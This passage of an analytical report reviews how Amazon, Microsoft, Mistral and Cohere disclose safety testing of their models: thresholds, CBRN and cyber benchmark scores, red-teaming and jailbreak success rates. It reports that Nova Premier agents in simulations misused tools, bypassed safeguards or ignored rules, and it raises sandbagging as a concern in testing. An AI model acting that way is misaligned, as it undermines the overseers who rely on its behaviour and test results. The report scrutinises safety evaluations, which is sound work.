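- **Can business risks stand in for catastrophic ones?** Cohere's customers can check for discrimination, insecure code and data leaks, and these harms happen now. But customers bear the cost of those failures themselves, whereas the victims of a biological or large cyberattack might have no contract with Cohere at all.

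- **Were these frontier models?** The companies' own statements conflict. Mensch conceded in June 2026 that Mistral does "not yet own the best language models", according to The Next Web. In September he called the American lead "not extremely large". He also told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos, as The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports. If he is right, Mistral can hardly plead weakness in cybersecurity. Cohere put "Frontier Model" in the title of its framework, yet BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI* describes a company that has chosen smaller, custom models over frontier ones. On the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents* gives only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models as examples of those the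 safety chapter covers.

- **Whose template was it?** Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, he compares the large laboratories to the three credit-rating firms that American regulators endorsed in 1975, which later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. He wants the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry, as Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*. His objection gives a company a reason to reject the leaders' template, but it does not show which template Cohere used in its place. The dates and wording of the documents are better evidence of that.

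## Amazon Nova: do the leaders' headings come with the leaders' tests?

Amazon has published more explicit tests against its own thresholds than Microsoft, Mistral or Cohere, so its documents are the best place to check whether the leaders' methods spread along with their headings. Amazon releases each family of Nova models with a technical report that doubles as a model card. It later published a paper for each of two models, Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite, with results under its Frontier Model Safety Framework. The technical reports name many tests and testers, but nearly all the safety results are in the two later papers.

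### What Amazon published at launch

Amazon announced the first Nova models in December 2024, two months before it had a safety framework, and advertised them as having "frontier intelligence". *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, later reissued as a preprint (Amazon, 2025), describes the engineering in some detail. It lists the chips used for training and the average time to restart training after a failure on Amazon's own chips (6.5 minutes), but gives no parameter count. It sorts the training data into licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available material without naming datasets, though Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* credited Amazon for stating how it acquires data.

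The safety chapter describes how four outside testers worked. ActiveFence, a content-moderation company, wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. Deloitte asked 30 questions to test whether the models could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. The Gomes Group, a chemistry research group at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the models on 39 hazardous chemicals and 362 common ones. Nemesys Insights, which assesses the national-security risks of AI models, had eight experts spend six hours planning how a non-state group might obtain radioactive or nuclear material. Amazon published no scores from any of these tests.

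Amazon had a framework by the time it released Nova Premier, and the launch report, *Amazon Nova Premier* (30 April 2025), has a paragraph on each of its three domains: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. In each paragraph, Amazon (2025) lists the benchmarks and reviewers it used and concludes that Premier is below the critical threshold, but gives no score. A table in the same report compares Premier's ordinary performance with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 on more than a dozen tests.

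The Nova 2 report followed in December 2025 and used almost the same wording for three models, Lite, Pro and Omni. Amazon named more outside companies that had checked the models' safeguards, including Gray Swan and Enkrypt AI, but summed up its safety evaluations as "strong performance". The safety section's only table measures how well Nova models recognise harmful content written by other people. Amazon calls this "not directly related to model safety".

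### The three thresholds

The framework sets one critical threshold in each domain. If tests before release show that a model has reached a threshold, Amazon can still release it publicly, but promises to do so only with suitable safeguards.

A model reaches the threshold for CBRN weapons if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public tools or research and "enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for cyber operations at a model that lets someone without expertise find and exploit "high-value vulnerabilities" that they could not with existing public tools and research. For AI research, a model would have to replace human researchers and "fully automate" the work of creating and releasing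 frontier models that pose a severe risk, for example by speeding up the development of CBRN weapons.

Amazon's thresholds are high. The Frontier Model Forum found that published frameworks typically define their biological thresholds by whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy" a biological threat. Amazon's threshold is met only if a non-expert could reliably both produce and deploy a weapon. The AI research threshold is higher still, since a model that did half of Amazon's research would arguably remain below it. Amazon's papers also have no intermediate level like OpenAI's High, which lets readers see when a model is approaching the most serious category.

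The cyber threshold also changes within the Nova 2 Lite paper. Krishna and colleagues first define it by what a non-expert could do, but conclude that the model would not help "moderately skilled actors" find and exploit "novel" vulnerabilities. A model could pass one version and fail the other, because moderately skilled people need less help than beginners and novel vulnerabilities are harder to find than known ones.

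Neither evaluation gives a benchmark score that would cross a threshold. In the Premier paper, Krishna and colleagues write that the definition of each threshold "is based on results" from the tests. They probably mean that the results decide whether a model has crossed it, but an outsider still cannot tell what result would have stopped Amazon from releasing the model unchanged.

### Tests of help with CBRN weapons

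Both evaluations start with automated tests, most of them designed by outside researchers. The table gives the share of questions or tasks each model got right, as Krishna and colleagues reported with Nova 2 Lite. Nova Pro is a first-generation model.

| Test | What it covers | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
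| WMDP-Chem | 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions on correcting an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 open-ended questions on errors in laboratory protocols | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in complex virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | 40 hacking challenges | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
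| Cybench, guided | The same challenges with structured help | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The three models scored nearly the same on the multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 25%. On the practical tests, Premier did much better than Nova Pro. Nova 2 Lite, a cheaper and faster model, roughly matched Premier.

The virology result deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Krishna and colleagues show how hard the test is by noting that expert virologists average 22.1% even with internet access, but they do not mention that both Premier and Nova 2 Lite scored above that average. The Premier evaluation of July 2025 did not include the test, so Amazon first published Premier's score about nine months after releasing the model. A beginner would still need hands-on skill and materials to make a pathogen. But the scores rule out one simple argument for safety, that the models know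 less than the experts a malicious person would otherwise need.

The human tests are more informative. For Premier, Nemesys selected 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer blind, from 0 to 10. Krishna and colleagues report that Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for safety risk, where lower is safer.

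Of those 78 answers, 44 were to prompts that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Krishna and colleagues call this a 61% false-negative rate, which implies a total of about 72 such prompts, though they do not report the total. They also do not say whether Amazon's content filters were on. If the filters were on, they let through most of these prompts, but if they were off, customers may have better protection than the figure suggests.

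Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely displayed an emergent capability that is necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats, and called its analysis limited and exploratory. The experts judged written answers, and no untrained person tried to use them, so the study could not show how much the model would help a non-expert. It also did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon's outside partners had worked on chemical and nuclear scenarios before Premier's launch, but neither the launch report nor the evaluation gives their results. Krishna and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that external reviewers "concur that the model remains safe for public release". That claim is broader than Nemesys's reported conclusion, which concerns only the threshold for biological threats.

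The CBRN evaluation of Nova 2 Lite was much larger. Amazon worked with Nemesys on an uplift study, which tests how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it. Nearly 800 people took part, compared with 16 in each of Anthropic's recent expert scenarios. Krishna and colleagues report that the model remained below the "overall" CBRN threshold but that its help improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring on relevant topics.

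By publishing this result, Amazon showed that its tests could produce bad news and change what the company did. But Krishna and colleagues describe the study in a single paragraph. They do not say who the participants were, how many worked on each kind of weapon, how long they had, whether a control group worked without the model, or how large the radiological effect was. They also do not report repeating the study with the new filters in place.

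The paper also gives no separate finding for radiological weapons, though it puts Nova 2 Lite below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons individually, and below the threshold overall. Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so a model that crossed it for radiological weapons alone would cross it overall. Better attack planning may well not be enough to reliably produce and deploy a device, in which case the overall finding is right. Without an effect size, outsiders have to rely on the judgment of Nemesys and Amazon.

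### Tests of help with cyberattacks

Cybench has 40 challenges, so each one is worth 2.5 percentage points. Without guidance, Nova Pro and Premier each solved one challenge and Nova 2 Lite solved four. With guidance, the older models each solved three and Nova 2 Lite solved six. Krishna and colleagues describe this as a 7.5% improvement, which is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase was larger, since the number of solved challenges quadrupled without guidance and doubled with it, though from a very low base.

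Most of the gains were on easy challenges. Nova 2 Lite also scored above 85% on two tests of cybersecurity knowledge, so it was far better at answering questions about attacks than at carrying them out. Because the challenges are public, the training data might have included solutions, which would raise scores. The low scores are therefore fairly good evidence that these models were weak at hacking.

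Why they failed is less clear. In one challenge, Premier worked out how to craft a malicious file, but Amazon's content filters blocked it before it could write the final code. Krishna and colleagues concluded that Premier chose not to finish several cryptographic puzzles, "likely reflecting alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If that is right, the low scores partly measure Premier's caution, and an attacker who got past the refusals would have a more capable assistant than the scores suggest. But this reading may be too generous, since a weak model would produce similar transcripts.

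In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry, written for the G7 questionnaire, Amazon says it tests models against its thresholds with "maximal capability assessments", but a test in which filters stop the model partway does not measure maximal capability.

Amazon's own security teams carried out the human tests for Premier. They tried to get it to build malware that would evade detection, and gave it old versions of open-source software to see whether it could find flaws that developers had since fixed. They concluded that its guardrails worked. The paper does not report how many people took part, how many attempts they made or how many of those attempts succeeded.

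The tests of Nova 2 Lite were more realistic. Krishna and colleagues used Hack The Box, a training platform with simulated company networks, and chose private challenges whose solutions the model could not have seen. The model first worked alone, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally as an assistant to a person. They found a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, "within 10% of human baseline", and no improvement large enough to cross the threshold. They do not say who made up the human baseline, and the phrase could mean an improvement of up to 10% over people working alone or a score close to theirs.

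Neither paper names an outside reviewer for cyber operations, although Nemesys and METR reviewed the other two domains. It is still plausible that both models were below the cyber threshold, mainly because they solved so few challenges. The guardrail findings add little support because Amazon alone ran the exercises and published no counts.

### Tests of automated AI research

The AI research finding has the best support. Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks in which a model works by itself with limited computing resources. In one task, the model has to repair a deliberately damaged language model. Premier diagnosed much of the problem but submitted a model that crashed during scoring. Nova 2 Lite tried to copy parameters from a smaller model whose dimensions did not match. In another task, it had to train a model using a restricted set of operations and overlooked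 the training step. Neither model came close to replacing Amazon's researchers.

METR read Premier's full transcripts for six tasks and rescored the submissions. It found each solution either broken or materially worse than a reference solution, and judged that better prompting or modest extra training was unlikely to change the conclusion. Its one reservation was that Amazon's filters had been active during some simulated scenarios. It recommended repeating certain tests with safeguards off to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

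Amazon quoted METR's statement on Nova 2 Lite. METR concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, based primarily on transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon had supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that weak testing had badly understated the model's ability. METR says where its evidence came from, so readers can see that it reviewed Amazon's results and did not test the model independently. METR, Amazon's main outside reviewer in this domain, had also commented on drafts of the framework and so helped shape the standard it was applying. Neither point casts much doubt on the finding, because both models were far from the threshold.

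Premier's behaviour was more worrying than its research ability. Amazon put copies of the model into 100 simulated research projects, where they worked together or competed, and had other AI models judge whether the copies misused tools, bypassed safeguards or ignored the simulation's rules. The judges flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents and 17.4% of Nova Pro's. They flagged at least one agent in 56% of the scenarios with Premier and in 33% of those with Nova Pro.

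Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's ability to handle more complex interactions, and say that no behaviour crossed a critical threshold on review. But the threshold in this domain is about automating AI research, and a model could break rules often without being able to do that. The result belongs with the leaders' tests of how a model behaves, and Amazon's framework has no threshold for such behaviour.

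The Nova 2 Lite paper does not report this test, though its introduction still mentions "multi-agent stress tests" as part of the method. Amazon had said in December that it ran internal simulations on Nova 2 Lite, Pro and Omni, but it published no flag rates for any of them, so readers cannot tell whether the rise from Nova Pro to Premier continued. The Nova 2 report also mentions D-REX, a benchmark for deceptive reasoning that Amazon built with partners, but gives no Nova score on it.

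### Amazon compared Nova's risks only with other Nova models

The Premier evaluation compares the model only with Nova Pro, and the Nova 2 Lite evaluation compares that model only with Pro and Premier. Neither gives a rival model's score on a dangerous-capability test. The Premier paper says only that leading systems generally score between 40% and 90% on hazardous-knowledge tests, citing documents from OpenAI and Google. Almost any competent model would fall within that range.

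Amazon put much more effort into comparing ordinary performance. At the Nova 2 launch, it reported that Nova 2 Lite equalled or beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 of 15 benchmarks, GPT-5 Mini on 11 of 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 of 18. When it could not find a rival's score for the technical report, it often ran the test itself.

A comparison with the leaders' models would have helped Amazon's case. Several of the tests were public. If stronger models with more severe risk findings were already available, Nova would probably have added little danger. Mistral and Cohere openly make this argument for lighter duties. Comparing a model only with its predecessor shows whether Amazon's models are becoming more capable, but not whether they add to the help already available.

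### The delays and the missing evaluations

Amazon released Nova 2 Lite on 2 December 2025, and its evaluation is dated 27 January 2026, 56 days later. Premier's launch report is dated 30 April 2025, and its evaluation appeared in July, 62 to 92 days later. The evaluation cites documents that its authors consulted on 23 June, so they were still working on it at least 54 days after the launch.

Amazon's delays were more than twice as long as the roughly three weeks Google took to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Amazon published a model card and its threshold findings on launch day, and only the supporting evidence came late.

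The delay kept an important finding about Nova 2 Lite from the public. In the December report, Amazon wrote that it was continuing its assessments, that "current evaluations with Nemesys" put Nova 2 below the CBRN threshold, and that releasing it posed no elevated security risk. The report did not mention radiological weapons. Eight weeks later, readers learned that the model had improved the planning of radiological attacks and that Amazon had added safeguards in response. Amazon has not said whether it added them before or after customers got access.

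Only Premier and Nova 2 Lite have a published detailed evaluation, so Nova 2 Pro, which Amazon called its most intelligent reasoning model, lacks one. Amazon said in December that it had tested Pro in detail and with outside assessors, so it presumably has results it could publish. Pro was a preview at launch, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*. In January, Krishna and colleagues promised safety reports on other Nova models as they became generally available, which may explain why Pro's did not appear with Lite's.

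Amazon reported a threshold finding for Nova 2 Omni but no scores, saying it reserved detailed testing for Lite and Pro. It reported neither for Nova 2 Sonic, the speech model. Krishna and colleagues say the framework requires a rigorous risk assessment before every release, so either Amazon assessed Sonic without saying so or it does not consider Sonic a frontier model. The first generation of Nova models came out before the framework, and Nova Pro's scores are public only because Amazon used it as a baseline.

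These gaps became more important when Amazon cut back its Nova line in July 2026. Playtech's *Amazon trage frâna în cursa AI*, citing Reuters, reported that Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic would continue for the time being, along with Nova Forge, a service companies use to build their own versions of Nova. Amazon has published a full evaluation of only one of the two models. Forge customers can add their own data early in training, which could change how a model behaves, and neither model's evaluation covers the versions they build.

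It is less clear whether Amazon tested Ergo, its December 2026 release, against the framework's thresholds. Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model* reports that Amazon assessed the model for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy. That article, Business Standard's *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) and Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* do not mention a test against the thresholds, though Amazon may have published one with the weights or may still do so. If Amazon keeps to its earlier pace, an evaluation would appear in late January or February 2027.

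The usual delay would do more harm with Ergo. Amazon's case for Premier and Nova 2 Lite relies partly on refusals, content filters and monitoring on its own servers, which it could strengthen after the radiological finding. People who download Ergo can run it without the filters or monitoring, and Amazon cannot add safeguards to their copies. A useful evaluation of Ergo would have to measure what the model can do without safeguards, as METR recommended for some of Premier's tests. Ideally, Amazon would have published that evaluation before the weights.

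### Amazon on the ten-row checklist

The marks below are for Nova. "Partly" means that Amazon gives some specific facts but leaves out an important part of the row.

| Row | Item | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architecture and size | Partly | Network type and training chips for the first generation, but no parameter counts |
| 2 | Training data | Partly | Types of source and languages, but no named datasets |
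| 3 | Capability benchmarks | Yes | Dozens of scores, with the leading laboratories' models for comparison |
| 4 | Misuse and over-refusal rates | Partly | A refusal rate for Premier on 120 biology prompts; no rate for refusing harmless requests |
| 5 | Red-teaming | Partly | Methods, partners and some prompt counts, but no attack success rates |
| 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes | Scores for Premier and Nova 2 Lite on CBRN and cyber tests, though few for the human tests; mostly descriptions for the AI research tests |
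| 7 | Finding against thresholds | Yes | Premier and Nova 2 Lite, Pro and Omni all below; nothing on Sonic |
| 8 | The model's own conduct | Partly | Flag rates for Premier and Nova Pro, but none for Nova 2 |
| 9 | Named outside testers | Yes | Nemesys, METR, Deloitte, the Gomes Group and others; none named for the cyber threshold |
| 10 | Safeguards and release decision | Partly | Conclusions on launch day, with the supporting evidence about two months later |

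Ergo would do better on row 1 because its size is public. Mint even reports that each layer has 256 experts, specialised sub-networks from which the model selects eight for each token, plus one that it always uses. Unless Amazon has published more than the launch coverage mentions, Ergo would do worse than Premier and Nova 2 Lite on rows 6, 7 and 9.

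## Microsoft Phi and MAI: can a long technical report replace a system card?

Amazon published brief safety conclusions with its Nova models and, for two of them, the supporting tests about two months later. Microsoft's 109-page technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it released on 2 June 2026, covers training, refusals and red-teaming in more detail than Amazon has given for Nova. But Microsoft left out tests for dangerous capabilities, and none of the documents it published with the model rates it under Microsoft's own safety framework.

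### Phi: safety tests for small, downloadable models

In a 2024 paper on the small Phi-3 models, Microsoft researchers described a "break-fix" cycle for making the models safer. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own products, looked for prompts that produced harmful answers. The developers then wrote training data aimed at those failures, retrained the model, ran safety benchmarks and gave the model back to the red team. They repeated this several times. Phi-3's technical report compares the share of harmful answers before and after this process. The researchers warned that both figures were inflated because the testers had been trying to provoke the model.

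The technical report on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, has a short safety chapter. Microsoft used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to simulate conversations in five categories and judge Phi-4's answers. It compared the results with those of earlier Phi models and other companies' small models. The AI Red Team then tested Phi-4 for two weeks and found that it behaved much like the Phi-3 family. The developers used further training to correct several risky behaviours. The researchers wrote that more red-teaming was needed across a wider range of harms. They reported no tests of whether Phi-4 could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

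These tests measure how readily a model gives harmful answers. They are less useful for a model with public weights, because a user can retrain a copy until it stops refusing. The model's knowledge then matters more than its refusals. Phi-4's small size is a partial defence, since stronger open-weight models were already available when Microsoft released it.

Microsoft's policy on small models is similar. Its safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), appeared two months after Phi-4 and covers only the company's most capable models. Models built mainly for "speed and efficiency" come under Microsoft's general rules on AI, so the lack of a threshold finding for Phi-4 is consistent with the framework. Amazon, however, ran threshold tests on Nova 2 Lite, a cheaper, faster model.

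### The first MAI models

Microsoft's AI division announced MAI-1-preview, its first language model built entirely in-house, on 28 August 2025, according to the systems-analysis.ru reference page *MAI (Microsoft)*. The announcement said Microsoft had trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and invited the public to try it on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, but it gave no safety results.

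Microsoft reported some test results for MAI-DS-R1, its modified version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. According to systems-analysis.ru, the model answered 99.3% of the prompts in a test on blocked topics. This figure measures willingness to answer, so it is not evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests. Microsoft also based some of its safety tests on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. MAI-DS-R1 falls outside this comparison because Microsoft did not build the underlying model.

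### What the MAI-Thinking-1 report covers well

By June 2026, Microsoft was publishing far more. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* is a traditional technical report that gives outside engineers much of the information they would need to build a similar model.

Like Amazon's Ergo, MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 962 billion parameters and uses 34.7 billion for each token, which Microsoft rounds to 1 trillion and 35 billion. In half of its 78 layers, the model selects 8 of 512 experts for each token.

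Microsoft AI also explains how it chose this design. Its engineers tested proposed changes on smaller models of several sizes, the smallest using 365 million parameters at a time, because improvements seen in small models often shrink in large ones. For example, they tried putting experts in every layer. This needed about as much computation as the chosen design to reach the same quality, but the chosen design took roughly 73% to 82% as long.

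Microsoft trained the model on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase and another 3.55 trillion in a later phase that emphasised science, mathematics and code. The text came from public and licensed sources, including websites, books, academic papers and the code-sharing site GitHub. Microsoft tried to remove AI-generated text and did not use distillation, which means training a model on the output of another company's model. Training used about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips at a single site. Microsoft reports that failures and other overhead took up 51 hours, about a tenth of the total, which implies that the run lasted roughly three weeks.

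None of the three leading laboratories gives this much detail in its system cards, so Microsoft does better than all three on rows 1 and 2 of the checklist.

The report is also more balanced than Microsoft's marketing. Surge AI, which supplies human raters, ran blind comparisons in which people judged two models' answers to the same prompt. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons and Sonnet in 45%, with 6% tied. Against the larger Claude Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% and lost 52%. Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), reports the win over Sonnet but not the loss to Opus. It compares the model with Opus only on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test on which MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8%, and calls the two "toe-to-toe" there.

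### Refusals and jailbreaks

Microsoft's safety results take up about four pages, though a separate section describes safety training. Microsoft AI tested how often the model refused harmless requests and how safely it handled sensitive ones, using another AI model as the judge. The report plots both rates for eight kinds of harm, including CBRN weapons, self-harm and cyberattacks, alongside Sonnet 4.6's results.

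Microsoft reports that MAI-Thinking-1 did better than Sonnet in five of the eight categories, with the largest gains on CBRN weapons, self-harm, and elections and politics. Microsoft's standard for "better" was lenient, because it counted any category where the model's point on the chart was above "and/or" to the right of Sonnet's. The model could therefore qualify by being safer but less helpful, or the reverse. The company still covers both halves of row 4, which Amazon did not do for Nova.

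In the launch post, Microsoft AI explained why it gives refusals so much weight, writing that its models should not refuse legitimate requests "under the guise of safety". In training, it penalized both harmful answers and needless refusals in the same scoring system, and the penalty depended on how severe the potential harm was.

To test for jailbreaks, Microsoft took about 2,500 harmful scenarios from outside vendors, its own red-teaming and public benchmarks, and turned them into about 9,500 prompts. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of prompts that got a harmful answer, so lower is safer) for three groups of prompts.

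| Group of prompts | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Compositional | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Adaptive | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 was close to the Claude models in all three groups, though it did not have the lowest rate in any of them, and it resisted two of the groups better than GPT-5.4. More than a quarter of the adaptive prompts succeeded against it. Amazon gave no comparable rates for Nova.

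Two features of the test make the comparison less certain, and they probably work in opposite directions. The rival models' results include their providers' safety filters, and Microsoft does not state whether MAI-Thinking-1 had filters too. If it did not, the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Microsoft also used its red team's findings in both the safety tests and the training data, so MAI-Thinking-1 may have been trained on material resembling the test, an advantage its rivals could not have had.

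### Red-teaming

Microsoft AI ran fifteen rounds of internal red-teaming while it developed the model. The testers were safety researchers and recruited outsiders, whom Microsoft screened for skill at writing adversarial prompts. They tested more than 2,170 scenarios, mostly in English, across 25 categories, and each scenario ran for five to ten turns.

Microsoft reports the results as relative changes. Between an early version and the final candidate, attack success in the highest-priority categories fell by about 22% overall. It fell by about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 22% fall could mean a drop from 50% to 39% or from 5% to about 4%. The reductions still suggest that red-teaming changed the model.

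The red team did not test the model as an agent using tools, although Microsoft promotes it for agentic coding. An agent can do harm by running code or deleting files, and testing only conversations would not reveal how often the model does so. Leading developers' system cards have sections on such behaviour.

Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors did further testing in areas where standard benchmarks are weakest, such as cyber misuse and mental health. They found that the model was vulnerable to one kind of automated attack and sometimes answered requests in less widely used languages that it refused in English. Microsoft trained the model to address both problems. Without giving numbers, it reports a "large reduction" in the first and says it closed much of the language gap, but it acknowledges that less common languages need more work.

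Microsoft does not name these vendors or any other outside safety tester. The only outside evaluator it names, Surge AI, judged whether answers were helpful and well written.

### The evaluations Microsoft left out

In the same passage on independent red-teaming, Microsoft AI writes that "structured dangerous-capability / uplift evaluations" are "out of scope for this release" but gives no reason. It cites published research on such tests in the same sentence, so it evidently knew about them.

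The most natural reading of "for this release" is that Microsoft did not carry out such evaluations before releasing the model, and nothing else in the safety chapters suggests otherwise. A narrower reading is possible because the sentence comes in a description of what the outside testers examined, so Microsoft may have run the tests internally and kept the results private.

The model's good results on CBRN prompts do not fill this gap. It handled sensitive requests more safely than Sonnet 4.6, or more helpfully when the requests were harmless, but the tests did not measure what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. This matters in practice because more than a quarter of adaptive prompts succeeded. FAR.AI recommended reporting results with and without safeguards for this reason.

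MAI-Thinking-1 may know a good deal of relevant science. MAI-Code-1-Flash, a smaller coding model that Microsoft developed from it, scored 84.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.2%. General science questions are a poor substitute for tests of weapons knowledge, and a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, but this result makes it harder to assume that MAI-Thinking-1 is too weak to be worth testing.

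Microsoft could have run the simpler tests without much difficulty. Amazon gave Nova multiple-choice tests on hazardous biology and chemistry, and public benchmarks of this kind take far less effort than an uplift study. Microsoft already had access to GPT-5.4 and two Claude models for its jailbreak tests, so it could also have compared them on dangerous knowledge, a comparison Amazon never published.

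### The model card and its later additions

Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, also from June 2026, is a few pages long. Microsoft is itself the provider, but the card has "The provider has not supplied this information" in six fields: training time, output formats, supported languages, additional assets, acceptable use policy and the public summary of training data. Microsoft could easily have filled in some of these, since the model produces only text and the technical report gives enough information to estimate the length of the main training run.

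For five more fields, including architecture and performance evaluations, the card refers readers to the technical report. It does the same for safety, where Microsoft promises "extensive detail". The report contains the results on refusals and jailbreaks and, a few pages later, the sentence excluding dangerous-capability tests. The card does not mention this exclusion.

Microsoft supplied some of the missing information later. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model's page in the Foundry cloud catalogue, describes its architecture and training and confirms that it produces text. The page also lists uses to avoid, including relying on the model alone for legal, medical or employment decisions, and running it as a fully autonomous agent on untrusted material without human oversight or other controls, which Microsoft has not evaluated. The warning about agents is consistent with the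 limits of the red-teaming. The page includes no safety results. It refers to a list of languages in a "§2.5" that it does not contain, which suggests that Microsoft copied the passage from a longer document.

Microsoft published its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) on 12 August, the day it put the model on the EU market. The summary follows a European form and fills in two of the empty fields, languages and the public data summary. It lists GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, among the sources. Microsoft also used conversations from the consumer version of its Copilot assistant, except those of people who had opted out. It does not identify the private datasets it acquired, citing confidentiality agreements.

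The documents give different end dates for the training data. The June card gives a cutoff of July 2025. In the August summary, Microsoft reports collecting web pages until December 2025 and some datasets "as late as July 2026", a month after the model's release. Microsoft may have trained the model further before the August launch, or may be using "cutoff" to mean different things. The catalogue still lists the model as version 2026-06-01, so readers cannot easily tell whether the June test results apply to the version customers now use.

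That matters because access widened. In June, customers had to request early access to a private preview. In August, Microsoft AI updated its launch post to announce that the model had moved to a public preview. The words "for this release" might have meant only the limited June launch. If so, August would have been a natural time to publish the missing evaluations, but neither the updated post nor the data summary contains them.

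### The coding models

Microsoft filled in more of the card for MAI-Code-1-Flash, which it released on the same day as MAI-Thinking-1. The card gives the model's size, its training dates and its scores on fifteen performance tests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 for comparison. For safety, it names three sets of cybersecurity and secure-coding tests, CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo, but gives no scores for them.

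Two months later, Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) repeated the safety passage word for word, again without scores. The new model could also read images, so the old wording may not have been sufficient. These cards suggest that Microsoft omits safety results even when it has run the tests. Rates of insecure code would be among the most useful figures to publish for a coding assistant.

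### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model that finds and repairs flaws in software. It is a specialised version of MAI-Code-1-Flash, which Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) traces back to MAI-Thinking-1. The model works inside MDASH, Microsoft's system for scanning code with several AI models, and only selected customers can use it.

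Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), reports that the model on its own scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit real flaws in web applications, and 0.651 on CRSBench, which tests systems that find and fix flaws from start to finish. The model scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, which measures the ability to write working exploits. When Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in the MDASH system with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the system's score on CyberGym, a collection of more than 1,500 vulnerability tasks, rose from 88.4% to 95.95%.

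The zeros are fairly good evidence that the model could not independently carry out the most dangerous part of an attack. They are weaker evidence about what it knows, because Microsoft tested the release version after safety training, so some failures could have been refusals. Krishna and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they interpreted Nova Premier's cyber results. Microsoft also gives no rival's score on the tests it ran on the model alone, so it is hard to tell how a figure such as 0.314 compares with other models' results.

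Microsoft's AI Red Team assessed the model in four parts:

- It measured the model's ability to write malware, find flaws in critical infrastructure, develop exploits and complete long tasks, in an environment cut off from the internet.
- An automated system tried to bypass the safeguards, drawing on more than a million jailbreak conversations.
- Microsoft's security experts tested the model by hand in realistic workflows.
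- An outside organisation made its own assessment.

This is closer to the leaders' practice than anything Microsoft published for MAI-Thinking-1. But Microsoft reports no results from its own three parts of the assessment beyond the benchmark scores already on the card. Microsoft also does not name the outside organisation, and says only that it found nothing of "critical severity", which does not rule out serious findings one level down.

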